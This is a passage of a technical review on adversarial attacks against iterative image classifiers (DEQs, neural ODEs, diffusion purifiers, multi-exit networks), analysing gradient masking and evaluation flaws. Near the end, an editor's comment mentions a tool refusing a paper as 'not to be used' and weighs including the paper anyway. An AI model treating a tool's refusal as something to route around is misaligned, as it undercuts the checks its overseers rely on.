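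Yang and colleagues did not report results for backpropagating through the solver's own eight iterations, which is the obvious control. They point out that a white-box attacker need not keep memory constant, and storing eight iterations is feasible. But one of their methods approximates the adjoint, and the other replaces the solver's steps with different ones. Without the control, it is unclear how much of the gap between 37.07% and 5.95% comes from the truncation and how much from other problems with following gradients on this network.

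They restored convergence either by allowing 18 forward and 20 backward iterations or by training with the unrolled gradient at the original 8/7 setting. Penalizing large values of $J$ during training did not restore it, even at eight times the usual strength. On the repaired models where they tested Square Attack, it was weaker than PGD with the unrolled gradient, as it normally is when gradients are informative.

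Even after the repairs, the fixed-point gradient wasn't the best choice for an attacker. On the model trained with unrolling, it left 48.03% robust accuracy, more than Square Attack did, while the unrolled gradient left 42.67%. Increasing the backward solver's iterations from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy by only about a point, so an unfinished backward solve can't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that this model produces its output by unrolling from state 8, so the unrolled gradient, though truncated, follows steps that the defender runs. The fixed-point gradient assumes an exact equilibrium, but the model's solver still had a relative error of 0.04.

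### Attacks on one state tested on another

In the second situation, the defender doesn't use the final state. Yang and colleagues proposed an early-state defense, which stops the solver at a fixed iteration and classifies the image from the state at that point. To choose the iteration, they ran PGD against the final state on a development set and picked the state that stayed most accurate. They also proposed an averaged-state defense, which classifies the image from the average of the states.

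The next table shows the results of attacking two converged models with unrolled gradients. The "intermediate" column uses a gradient from one state before the last, and the "averaged" column combines the gradients from all the states.

| Model | Defense | Clean | Final-state attack | Intermediate attack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point, 50/50 | Final state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 69.29% | 48.08% |
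| | Early state | 86.98% | 73.93% | 18.24% | 26.22% |
| | Averaged states | 75.12% | 39.18% | 68.83% | 49.10% |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 62.24% | 51.52% |
| | Early state | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% | 34.20% |
| | Averaged states | 79.67% | 49.02% | 55.10% | 47.12% |

Attacks on the 50/50 model transfer poorly between the final state and earlier states. The early-state defense keeps 73.93% accuracy under an attack on the final state, but only 12.44% under the strongest intermediate attack, which used the adjoint method. Testing only the final-state attack would therefore make the defense look much stronger than it is. The chosen intermediate attack, in turn, lowered the final state's accuracy only about four points from its clean level. The model trained with unrolling shows the same pattern with smaller gaps.

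Yang and colleagues see the extra accuracy of the early states as gradient obfuscation. That is a reasonable description of the test, since the attacker had no gradient for the state that produced the label. The final-state gradient still had some use, but it was the gradient of a different classifier. A defender who always stops at state 3 runs a complete three-iteration loop, and an attacker who differentiates the final state is using a loop that is too long. Yang and colleagues also made this mismatch as large as possible by choosing the early state on which that attack worked worst.

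The states of a DEQ don't always respond so differently. On a DEQ without adversarial training, PGD against the final state reduced accuracy to 2% at the first state and to zero at every later one. This suggests that adversarial training created the difference. It trained the network against attacks on the final state, so there was no particular reason for the earlier states to fail on the same images. Yang and colleagues take the success of all their attacks on the undefended model as evidence that the attacks are strong, but this is weak evidence because nearly any attack breaks an undefended network.

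The averaged-state defense was the best of the three under the strongest attack on each, but the improvement was modest. It scored 47.12% on the unrolled model, compared with 42.67% for the final state, and 39.18% on the 50/50 model, compared with 36.70%. The averaged gradient was the best attack on the unrolled model's averaged states. On the 50/50 model, the final-state attack worked better, perhaps because most of that model's 50 states are close to the final one.

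A larger DEQ weakens the case for intermediate attacks. It has 48 million parameters instead of 10 million, and Yang and colleagues also trained it with the unrolled gradient. The chosen intermediate attack was weaker than the final-state attack against its early-state defense, leaving 55.70% accuracy compared with 52.08%. The averaged-gradient attack was the strongest, leaving 48.88%. With the adjoint method, the paper lists identical figures for the final-state and intermediate attacks in every row, which suggests that the last adjoint estimate was also the best.

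Yang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with the same gradients. It is normally at least as strong as PGD, but here it was often weaker. With the averaged gradient, the smaller model's early-state defense kept 49.74% accuracy under AutoAttack and 34.20% under PGD. They suggest that AutoAttack overfits to a gradient that differs slightly from the defense's own. Whatever the cause, a tester has to take the lowest figure across both attacks. On that basis, the averaged-state defense reached 47.12% on the smaller DEQ and 51.70% on the larger one, against 48.51% and 52.19% for adversarially trained ordinary networks of the same sizes. The DEQs were slightly less robust, although the paper describes them as competitive or stronger.

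### Why unrolling state 1 hurts state 3

The defense that kept 29.38% reads its label from state 3. Yang and colleagues searched for the strongest attack on it by starting the unrolled steps at each state, with different values of $k$ and $\lambda$. The most damaging attack started from state 1 and took a single undamped step. Starting from state 3 itself gave a weak attack.

This makes sense because the loss comes from the state where the unrolled steps end, not the one where they begin. Starting at state 3 and taking one step gives the loss after four iterations, and more steps move it later still, so an attacker who wants to damage state 3 has to start before it. Yang and colleagues add that the solver must then carry the perturbation forward before it causes enough distortion. That helps explain the delay, but not why state 1 beats state 2, from which one step would lead to a third state.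 Perhaps the truncated gradient from state 1 happens to be better than the one from state 2.

The adjoint method has a simpler pattern. In the model trained with unrolling, the most damaging estimate for state $n$ was always $u_{n+1}$, which the update formula computes directly from $z_n$. For example, the attacker uses $u_4$ to attack state 3.

The best-performing unrolled attack ran two iterations, one by the solver and one plain step. It lowered the accuracy of a three-iteration defense to 29.38%, compared with 51.90% for an attack through the whole loop. Against the complete model, it lowered accuracy only to 62.24%, compared with 42.67% for the final-state attack. The two-iteration attack therefore worked much better against a defense that stopped at nearly the same point than against one that continued.

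That second comparison has an important limit, because Yang and colleagues chose each intermediate attack for doing the most damage to the early-state defense, then reported how the same attack affected the other defenses. The figures of 62.24% and 69.29% therefore don't represent the best intermediate attack on the final state. An attack from state 6 or 7 might have done much better. Their test of the adjoint estimates on the model trained with unrolling suggests this, because each later estimate gave a stronger attack on the final state than the one before it.

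### Training the intermediate states as well

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics*, tried to protect the solver's intermediate states as well as its final one. During training, they computed the loss from a randomly chosen state instead of always using the last. At test time, after every second solver iteration, they adjusted the input image with ten gradient steps that made the current prediction more confident, while keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They added these steps because attacked images tended to produce less confident predictions than clean ones.

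In their tests, they read the label from state 7 of 8. They ran 144 PGD attacks, covering every combination of starting state, one to nine unrolled steps, and a damping factor of 0.5 or 1, and reported the lowest accuracy. They trained some models on pictures attacked with ordinary PGD and others with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked pictures.

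| Training | New methods | Final-state PGD | Strongest of 144 PGD attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD pictures | None | 50.55% | 49.45% | 47.58% |
| PGD pictures | Both | 54.91% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
| TRADES | None | 51.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| TRADES | Both | 56.09% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

The first two rows are a good reason to test more than one gradient, because a designer who tested only the final state would have chosen the weaker model. Under the final-state attack, the new methods seem to add more than four points of robustness. Under the best of the 144 attacks, that gain disappears, and under AutoAttack the new model is almost four points worse.

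The results for TRADES with both methods are less favourable to intermediate states. The strongest of the 144 attacks started from state 3 and took five damped steps, but the best attack from each of the other states was within half a point of it. Starting from state 8 gave 55.68%, and starting from state 3 gave 55.18%. Since each figure is the best of many attempts, such a small gap is weak evidence about where an attack should start.

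The number of unrolled steps also fits the earlier explanation. The best attack from state 1 took eight steps, the best from state 2 took seven and the best from state 3 took five. Each attack covered eight or nine iterations in total, close to the seven the defender ran. Although these attacks start at intermediate states, they still finish the loop by another route and backpropagate through the steps they added.

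Damping made a bigger difference than the starting state. Without it, the strongest attack left 59.14% accuracy, four points more than with $\lambda = 0.5$. In the 2022 result, by contrast, a single undamped step was best. The targets differ, though. A short attack suited a defense that stopped at state 3, whereas state 7 is closer to the end of the loop. Without damping, one step worked best from every starting state in the 2023 test, so further steps made the gradient worse. A loop that overshoots its fixed point would behave like this, and damping would correct the overshoot. Yang, Li and colleagues likewise conclude that damped steps give a more accurate gradient.

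They describe the robustness of this model as similar across settings, which is true for PGD and Square Attack but not for APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size. When they gave APGD the unrolled gradient from state 3, robust accuracy was 53.29% with five steps and 56.75% with four, so a tester who chose four would have overstated robustness by more than three points. Five steps from states 4, 5 and 6 gave between 53.38% and 53.92%. The network was trained with five unrolled steps, which may be why five worked best.

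The test-time adjustment also needs stronger attacks, because the gradients in this evaluation don't pass through it. For the TRADES model with only this adjustment added, accuracy was 51.41% under attacks designed for the defense and 51.58% under attacks made on the plain model, so the supposedly adaptive attacks were barely stronger. The 51.50% under AutoAttack could therefore be well above the true robust accuracy. That figure is only 2.36 points higher than the 49.14% listed for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, and the adjustment slows the DEQ from about 95 images per second to 12.

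### Gradient masking in neural ODEs

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) have a similar loop. The state follows a learned differential equation $dz/dt = f(z)$, and a numerical solver carries it from the start time to the end time. Some solvers use fixed steps, while adaptive solvers estimate the error of each step, repeat the step at a smaller size if the error is too large, and use the estimate to choose the next step size. With an adaptive solver, the number and size of the steps can therefore change when the attacker changes the picture.

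*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a neural ODE that provably keeps small changes in its starting state from growing without limit. An ordinary network with only its first layer replaced by this ODE reached 91.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.35% under 20 PGD updates, without adversarial training. The same ordinary network trained with TRADES reached only 76.29% and 45.24%, but the neural ODE's results did not hold up.

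The new network was not robust to other attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, reduced its accuracy to 0%. SPSA, which estimates a gradient by comparing the loss at random nearby images, reduced it to 11.68%. The TRADES network kept 39.77% and 65.97% accuracy under the same two attacks, respectively. The stability theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that some sufficiently small change is harmless, and that change may be far smaller than the attacker's bound.

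Huang, Yu and colleagues traced the false robustness to the adaptive solver. Versions of a larger network with either of two fixed-step solvers had 0% robust accuracy under PGD, while a version with the adaptive solver DOPRI5 had 71.20%. Tightening DOPRI5's error tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered this to 63.87%. They argue that a loose tolerance lets the step sizes vary more as the image changes, which disturbs the gradient. In one example with the stricter tolerance, the solver took three steps after the first PGD update and four after the thousandth.

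The evidence that the solver matters is good, but the proposed mechanism is less certain. The fixed-step solvers used a step of 1 on an interval that appears to have length 1, so they took a single step while DOPRI5 took two to four. Testing a fixed-step solver with several smaller steps would have separated the effect of adapting the step size from that of taking more steps. Tolerance also had no consistent effect on the other adaptive solvers. And the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded using gradients through an adaptive solver, so those gradients can't have been useless. PGD may have failed partly because of its loss, which gives almost no gradient when a network is very confident.

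The same warning sign appeared in SODEF, a later defense based on neural ODEs with stable equilibrium points. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports gradient masking in SODEF, against which RayS, an attack that doesn't use gradients, was stronger than AutoAttack.

### Later work on DEQs

There appear to be no new attacks on DEQs from 2025 or 2026. An alternative to attacking a model is certifying it, which means proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Much of that work covers only monotone DEQs, a restricted type guaranteed to converge, but *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses randomized smoothing, which labels a picture by majority vote over many noisy copies. A certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of gradient, so it avoids the problem of intermediate states.

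*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) presents another recent design that could make the attacker's gradient more reliable. Gradients through ordinary DEQs are approximate, whereas this version allows exact gradients and needs far fewer evaluations of the layer. McCallum and colleagues developed it to make training more stable, but it would also give testers the control missing from the 2022 experiments, a gradient through the iterations that the defender actually ran, although only for models built this way.

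## Does a loss on every step or every exit make attacks stronger?

Yang and colleagues attacked a DEQ through one intermediate state at a time, or through an average over all of them. An attacker can also keep the loss at the end of the loop and add losses at earlier iterations. The gradient then still covers every iteration, but the gradients from the added losses pass back through fewer of them. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) tried this on diffusion purifiers and reported that robust accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Networks with several exits allow a similar attack because every exit already has its own loss.

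### A loss at every denoising step

Kang and colleagues were worried that gradients vanish or explode as they pass back through DiffPure's 100 steps. To address this, they compute a loss at intermediate steps by comparing pictures, instead of using the classifier's loss on the half-denoised picture. The classifier was trained on clean pictures, so its gradients on noisy ones are poor, and training a separate classifier for each noise level would take too much compute.

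DiffPure passes through every noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it. Let $u_t$ be the picture at noise level $t$ on the way up and $u'_t$ the picture at the same level on the way down. The attack maximizes

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\, d(u_t, u'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss on the cleaned picture, $d$ is a distance, $w(t)$ is a weight for each level and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the addition. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 1 and all the sampled levels count equally.

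The added loss pushes the purifier's picture away from the noised input without using the correct label. The attacker hopes that the classifier will mislabel a bad reconstruction. But a large distance isn't always bad for the defender. At noise level zero, $u_0$ is the attacked picture and $u'_0$ is the cleaned one, so a purifier that removes the whole perturbation produces a larger distance than one that leaves it in place. GDMP's guidance shrinks almost the same distance, and Lee and Kim found that this made GDMP easier to attack.

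The added loss also cannot repair a vanished classification gradient. PGD takes the sign of the sum of the two gradients. If the classification gradient is almost zero, the added gradient determines nearly every sign, and the attack mostly maximizes a distance unrelated to the label. If the classification gradient has exploded, the added gradient changes hardly any signs. Kang and colleagues accept that the added loss doesn't fix the classification gradient, but argue that distorting the reconstruction still makes a misclassification more likely.

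They also offer a theorem. It concerns the total variation distance between the distributions of $u_t$ and $u'_t$ for an attacked picture, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Up to two further positive terms, the bound is

$$D_{TV} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{E + C}, \qquad C = (L_u + 8M^2)\int_t^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

$E$ is the diffusion model's squared error on the attacked picture, $L_u$ limits its error on the clean one, $\beta$ is the rate at which noise enters, and $M$ is an upper limit on the length of the score, the vector the model estimates to denoise. Kang and colleagues conclude that driving the two distributions apart makes $E$ large, so the model's estimate of what natural pictures look like is wrong.

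That would follow only if $C$ were small. The score is roughly the noise divided by its variance, so its length is about 170 for a CIFAR-10 picture at DiffPure's setting. The integral over the whole loop is about 0.11. With these values, the right-hand side is about 80 even if $E$ is zero, but the left-hand side can't exceed 1. The bound is true but doesn't relate the added loss to the model's error, so the case for the loss depends on the experiments.

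### What the per-step loss contributed

On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy under the adjoint attack of Nie and colleagues and 46.88% under DiffAttack. With the larger classifier, robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.31%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by 10 to 13 points more than the adjoint attack did on each of three classifiers. A second type of purifier, built on the DDPM sampler, had 75.00% robust accuracy under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack.

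DiffAttack changes the gradient as well as the loss, replacing the adjoint gradient with checkpointing. For a batch of 16 pictures and a 20-step loop, checkpointing took 2.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 38.8, and a 1,000-step loop still fitted into four gigabytes. The comparison with Nie and colleagues therefore tests a new loss and a new gradient together, and Lee and Kim's results had shown that the adjoint gradient alone can overstate robustness by this much.

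Attacks with no per-step loss have reached nearly the same figures.

| Attack on DiffPure | Per-step loss | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradient | No | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Kang and colleagues | Yes | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Lee and Kim, coarser loop | No | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradient | No | 48.05% | – |
| Li and colleagues, exact gradient | No | – | 45.83% |

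Li and colleagues probably used the larger classifier. For each classifier, at least one attack without the extra loss comes within about half a point of DiffAttack. The simplest explanation is that most of the 24-point fall came from dropping the adjoint gradient.

Kassis and colleagues write that DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure, which conflicts with the description in *DiffAttack*. If they are right, the extra loss explains more of the attack's success, since it would have made up for a bad gradient. An attacker with a good gradient can get the same result without the extra loss.

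The direct test would be to set $\lambda$ to zero and leave everything else unchanged. The appendix to *DiffAttack* varies $\lambda$ but doesn't test zero. It reports robust accuracy of 54.69% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 46.88% for $\lambda = 1$ and 53.12% for $\lambda = 10$. On these figures alone, removing the loss would seem to raise robust accuracy by about eight points from its level at $\lambda = 1$, which is hard to reconcile with the table above.

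Chance may be the reason. Kang and colleagues state that they used 512 pictures and averaged over three seeds. Yet all of DiffAttack's main results against DiffPure, and all three figures in the test of $\lambda$, are multiples of 1/64. With 512 pictures, a result would be a multiple of 1/64 only about one time in eight. The figures look much more like results on 64 pictures, in which case the gap between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ is five pictures. The standard error of a difference between two such samples is almost nine points, so chance could explain the differences between weights, though it would be unlikely to explain a fall of 24 points.

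Kang and colleagues also tested where to apply the loss, using a third of the noise levels drawn from the whole range, the lowest third or the highest third. Spreading the loss over the whole range gave the strongest attack. They explain this as a compromise between gradient problems at one end and weak supervision at the other, but they are inconsistent about which end has the gradient problems. In one place they say the loss at high noise levels relieves these problems, and in another they say it suffers from them.

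The structure of the loop supports the first account, because the high noise levels come first in denoising and have the shortest path back to the image. But denoising starts from the picture where noising ended, so the two pictures are identical at the top level and have had little chance to diverge just below it. At the low levels they have diverged, but the gradient must pass through most of the loop. Spreading the loss across the levels avoids relying on either end. However, all three versions included the loss somewhere, so the experiment can't show that an attacker needs it.

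### The same gradient with and without the loss

Kassis and colleagues ran the missing comparison as part of their case for exact gradients. They rebuilt DiffAttack on their own gradient code and tested it with and without the per-step loss. Each version made up to 100 updates. On CIFAR-10, with the larger classifier, they averaged each gradient over ten runs and purified each picture ten times for scoring. On ImageNet, with a classifier called DeiT-S, they used 16 runs and eight purifications.

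They scored the results by majority vote and by the stricter worst-case rule, under which one wrong label in any purification breaks the picture.

| Defense | Score | With per-step loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 39.45% | 39.45% |
| | Worst case | 15.63% | 17.19% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 14.45% | 16.80% |
| | Worst case | 3.91% | 7.03% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | Majority vote | 42.21% | 32.81% |
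| | Worst case | 25.00% | 21.09% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the extra loss doesn't help and can hurt. They rely on the majority vote and treat small differences in the worst-case score as noise. That is a reasonable precaution, although both worst-case differences on CIFAR-10 favour the extra loss.

Each figure comes from 256 pictures, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about three points. The comparison between the two attacks is more precise than that, because both presumably used the same pictures and only those on which their results differ affect the comparison.

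For GDMP under majority vote, the gap is six pictures. If the attack with the extra loss broke six that the plain attack missed, and missed none that the plain attack broke, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. For a split of seven to one, which leaves the same gap, the figure would be 7%. The paper doesn't report the split, so the gap is weak evidence that the extra loss helps. The exact tie on DiffPure doesn't rule out a real difference either. If the attacks disagreed on 20 pictures and split them evenly, the result would still be compatible with a true difference of three points in either direction.

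Under majority vote on ImageNet, the plain attack beat the attack with the extra loss by 24 pictures. That gap would be more than twice its standard error even if the two attacks had used separate samples. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the extra loss probably weakened the attack there.

Kassis and colleagues use the ImageNet result to dismiss the small gain on GDMP. The result doesn't justify this, because they tested the extra loss on ImageNet only against DiffPure. A gain would also be most plausible on GDMP, because its guidance pulls the picture being repaired towards the noised input, while the extra loss pushes the two apart.

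The loss might have done more harm on ImageNet because of its weight. Kang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ from three values tried on CIFAR-10. If the distance sums differences over all pixel values, it grows with image size, and an ImageNet image has about 50 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The same $\lambda$ would then let the distance outweigh the classification loss. This explanation doesn't hold if the distance is an average over pixels.

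The choice of gradient mattered far more than the choice of loss. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffAttack left DiffPure with a worst-case accuracy of 33.79% when Wang, Fu and colleagues tested it with the faulty gradient code for their DiffHammer paper. The rebuilt version of DiffAttack left 15.63%. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain some of that 18-point gap, but the per-step loss made a difference of less than two points on the same defense and score.

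### Three ways to attack a network with several exits

An intermediate loss has a clearer purpose in a multi-exit network, because any exit might supply the label. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added six side exits to ResNet-38, an ordinary image classifier, for a total of seven. A picture leaves at the first exit where the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below a threshold. Here, "the adaptive network" means the complete classifier with this rule.

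Write $L_i(x)$ for the loss at exit $i$ of $N$. Hu and colleagues define three attacks, each within the usual bound on the perturbation:

$$x_i = \arg\max_{x'} L_i(x'), \qquad x_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{x'} \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N L_j(x'), \qquad x_{\text{max}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}} \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N L_j(x').$$

The single attack targets one exit, and the average attack targets all of them together. The max-average attack makes a separate image against each exit, then keeps the one with the highest average loss.

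With a perfect optimizer, max-average could not reach a higher average loss than the average attack, because the average attack searches all the allowed pictures and max-average chooses among only $N$. PGD is imperfect, so $N$ separate attempts may find a picture that one attempt misses, but they take about $N$ times as much computation. The picture with the highest average loss also may not be the one the attacker needs, since only one exit gives the label.

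Hu and colleagues trained the network adversarially in three ways, using images from the single attack on the final exit, the average attack or the max-average attack. The table shows the adaptive network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with 20 updates.

| Attack | Trained on final exit | Trained on average | Trained on max-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 12.02% | 71.56% | 69.71% |
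| Exit 2 | 5.58% | 66.67% | 63.11% |
| Exit 3 | 42.73% | 60.65% | 60.72% |
| Exit 4 | 34.95% | 50.17% | 47.82% |
| Exit 5 | 41.77% | 44.83% | 45.53% |
| Exit 6 | 41.68% | 45.83% | 44.12% |
| Final exit | 42.74% | 47.52% | 49.82% |
| Average | 9.14% | 42.09% | 43.32% |
| Max-average | 7.15% | 40.53% | 43.43% |

The first column shows how a defense can look safe when the attack targets a different exit from the ones many pictures use. A tester who attacked the final exit, as one would with an ordinary network, would report 42.74% accuracy, but an attack on the second exit leaves only 5.58%. Training protected only the final exit, and many pictures leave through earlier ones. The DEQs of Yang and colleagues behaved the same way when the defender read the label from an early state.

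On this network, the average and max-average attacks come close to the best single attack but don't beat it. They don't require the tester to know which exit is weak, but averaging spreads the effort over seven exits when attacking one would have been enough.

Once training covers all the exits, the pattern reverses. Attacks on the first exits become the weakest, and those on the last few become the strongest single attacks. A picture that fools exit 1 may not make that exit confident enough to stop the network, which then continues and can still recover the correct label. Combining the exits now helps a little, improving on the best single attack by 4.3 points for the network trained on average pictures but by only 0.8 points for the one trained on max-average pictures.

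A second network, based on the smaller MobileNetV2 with three exits, gave less consistent results. After it was trained on pictures from the max-average attack, the final-exit attack left its accuracy at 46.99% and the average attack at 47.00%, while the max-average attack left it three points higher. The best attack therefore depends on both the architecture and the training. Without adversarial training, the choice of attack hardly matters, because every attack on every exit took both networks below 0.4% accuracy.

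Hu and colleagues also tried weighting the exits randomly in the loss. The ResNet trained with max-average pictures kept 44.86% accuracy under this attack, slightly more than with equal weights, so random weighting did not make the attack stronger.

They take the lowest figure in each column as the network's robustness. For the last column that is 43.32%, about one point above the 42.29% of an ordinary ResNet-38 with adversarial training. But this method understates what an attacker with all nine pictures could do. The attack on exit 6 and the average attack may fool the network on different pictures, and an attacker can use whichever works. If robustness were scored picture by picture, as AutoAttack does, the multi-exit network could easily lose its one-point lead.

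None of the three losses includes the exit rule, either. To fool the adaptive network, the attacker needs a wrong prediction with high confidence at one exit and low confidence at every exit before it. The average attack instead raises the loss at all the exits, including those the image will never reach. Attacking each exit in turn, with a term that keeps confidence low at the earlier ones, would match the defense more closely.

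### How well attacks carry from one exit to another

*NEO-KD* measures how an attack on one exit affects the others, which the adaptive network's accuracy doesn't show. It uses a network with seven exits, trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The experiment took test pictures that every exit labelled correctly, attacked each exit separately with 50 PGD updates, and recorded how often the attacked pictures fooled each of the seven exits. These are the success rates for an adversarially trained network, rounded to whole percentages.

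| Exit attacked | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 27% | 28% | 32% | 73% | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 16% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 21% | 36% | 80% |

An attack succeeds less often at exits farther from the one it targets, whether they come earlier or later. An attack on the first exit fools that exit four times out of five but fools the last exit only about one time in eight. An attack on the middle exit carries over best, though it fails on most pictures at every other exit. The paper justifies its defense by the danger that an attack on one exit will damage all the others, but the average success rate over all pairs of different exits is only 23.68%. For a tester, this means that a failed attack on one exit is little evidence that another exit is safe.

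The defense in *NEO-KD* trains each exit's output on an attacked picture to resemble the average output of the neighbouring exits on the clean picture. It also assigns each exit a different set of wrong classes, so that the exits make different mistakes. The average transfer rate falls to 20.12%, which the paper attributes to weaker dependence between exits.

The diagonal of the same table suggests another explanation. Attacks on the new network also succeed less often at the exit they target, averaging 60.8% instead of 77.2%. Transfer as a share of that success rose slightly, from 31% to 33%. The defense made individual exits harder to fool, but these figures don't show that it made their mistakes more independent.

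The paper also compares the two combined attacks, this time scoring every exit separately and averaging the accuracies. The average attack was stronger on all five image datasets. Against the new defense, it reduced accuracy to 44.20% on CIFAR-10 and 22.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.30% and 28.96% for max-average. The comparison favours the average attack because the network had trained on max-average images and because the score is almost exactly what the average attack is designed to lower. On the adaptive ResNet of Hu and colleagues with the same kind of training, where only one exit supplies the label, the two attacks were equally strong.

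On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack left the new defense with 39.35% accuracy, while PGD with 100 updates and the averaged loss left it with 22.82%. This is surprising because AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD and should be at least about as strong. *NEO-KD* notes that such attacks become weaker when all the exits count, but doesn't explain why in its main text. One possibility is that AutoAttack stops working on a picture as soon as it counts as misclassified, which could happen while several of the seven exits still give the correct label. PGD continues to raise the loss at all of them. The paper also lists the same accuracy for AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack at each of the seven exits, which may be a copying error.

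In another test, the defender runs the network until an exit is confident enough, then combines that exit's prediction with those of all the earlier exits. The attacks still use the average of the separate losses, so they target seven individual classifiers instead of the combined prediction. The new defense performed better at every computing budget, but its lead might have been smaller or absent if the attacks had targeted the combined prediction.

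Some attacks on these networks are designed to delay the exit rather than change the label. They alter the picture to keep confidence low at the early exits, which forces the network to run more of its blocks and removes the time and energy savings the exits were meant to provide.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out LAFEAT. The research notes record that a tool refused one copy of that paper as "not to be used", and they do not settle whether the refusal covers the whole paper. If it does not, LAFEAT can go in after the multi-exit attacks. The pages also held no multi-exit work newer than NEO-KD (2023). -->

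## Does an attack on the first pass carry over to the full loop?

An attack on the first exit of a multi-exit network ignores every later block, and iterative classifiers allow a similar attack. Some make an ordinary first pass before iterating. Others add a loop to a fixed network, usually called the static model, that also works without the loop. An attacker can compute gradients on the first pass or the static model alone, then test the altered image on the full loop. This attack has the largest possible mismatch in iteration count with the full loop. It also needs the least computation, because each gradient takes no more work than on an ordinary classifier.

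Whether the picture still works depends partly on how much of the first pass survives in the final state.

### CNN-F: attacking before the feedback starts

At each iteration, CNN-F, the feedback network of Huang, Gornet and colleagues, moves its features part of the way towards those it generates from its provisional label. The step size in the main experiments was 0.1, so after two iterations the features that feed the later layers are still 81% from the image and 19% generated. This suggests that an attack on the first pass has a good chance of carrying over to the full loop.

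The activation units change more abruptly, because the sign of the feedback $g$ decides which inputs $f$ get through:

$$\sigma(f) = \begin{cases}\max(f,0) & \text{if } g \ge 0\\ \max(-f,0) & \text{if } g < 0.\end{cases}$$

A feature that was active in the first pass can therefore turn off in the next. This switch has no useful derivative, because the output jumps when $g$ changes sign and otherwise doesn't depend on $g$.

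Huang, Gornet and colleagues attacked either the output of the first pass or the output of the last iteration, which they call an "end to end" attack. They read the label from the last iteration or from the average score across all iterations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after adversarial training. The ordinary network has only one pass, so it has one figure for each kind of attack.

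| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end to end | – | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end to end | – | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Pictures made on the ordinary network | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

PGD on the first pass leaves the lowest accuracy whether the label is read from the last iteration or from the average. Its lead is half a point for the last iteration, far less than the variation between training runs, and six points for the average, perhaps because the average includes the first pass's own scores. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the end-to-end PGD attack was slightly stronger than the first-pass attack against the last iteration (78.34% accuracy compared with 79.19%) and slightly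 weaker against the average (79.89% compared with 79.55%). SPSA left accuracy there at 87% to 88%, and transferred pictures left it at about 83%.

The SPSA results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the end-to-end gradients were bad, so the PGD results don't show that an attacker can ignore the feedback. SPSA, which doesn't backpropagate, is usually much weaker than PGD. Accuracy is 24 points higher under SPSA than under PGD on the ordinary network and 20 points higher on CNN-F's first pass, but only two points higher end to end. Aiming SPSA at the last output instead of the first lowers accuracy by 17 points, while PGD gains nothing from the same change. With good gradients, PGD should have gained something too, so the true robust accuracy of CNN-F is probably well below 48.90%.

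The same attack also reverses the ranking of CNN-F and the ordinary network. When SPSA targets each network's actual output, the ordinary network keeps 66.61% accuracy and CNN-F keeps 51.46%. The ranking doesn't reverse on Fashion-MNIST, where both keep 87.33%.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues attribute the weakness of the end-to-end attack to the switching units, whose derivatives they had to approximate, and to the depth of the unrolled network. To check for gradient obfuscation, they also tried SPSA and transferred pictures, and neither attack beat the best PGD result. That check catches only obfuscation bad enough to make PGD weaker than those two attacks. The end-to-end result is even more suspicious because the network was trained on pictures made by PGD on the first pass. The DEQs of Yang and colleagues were most vulnerable at the states that training had not protected, and one would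 expect the same of CNN-F's later outputs.

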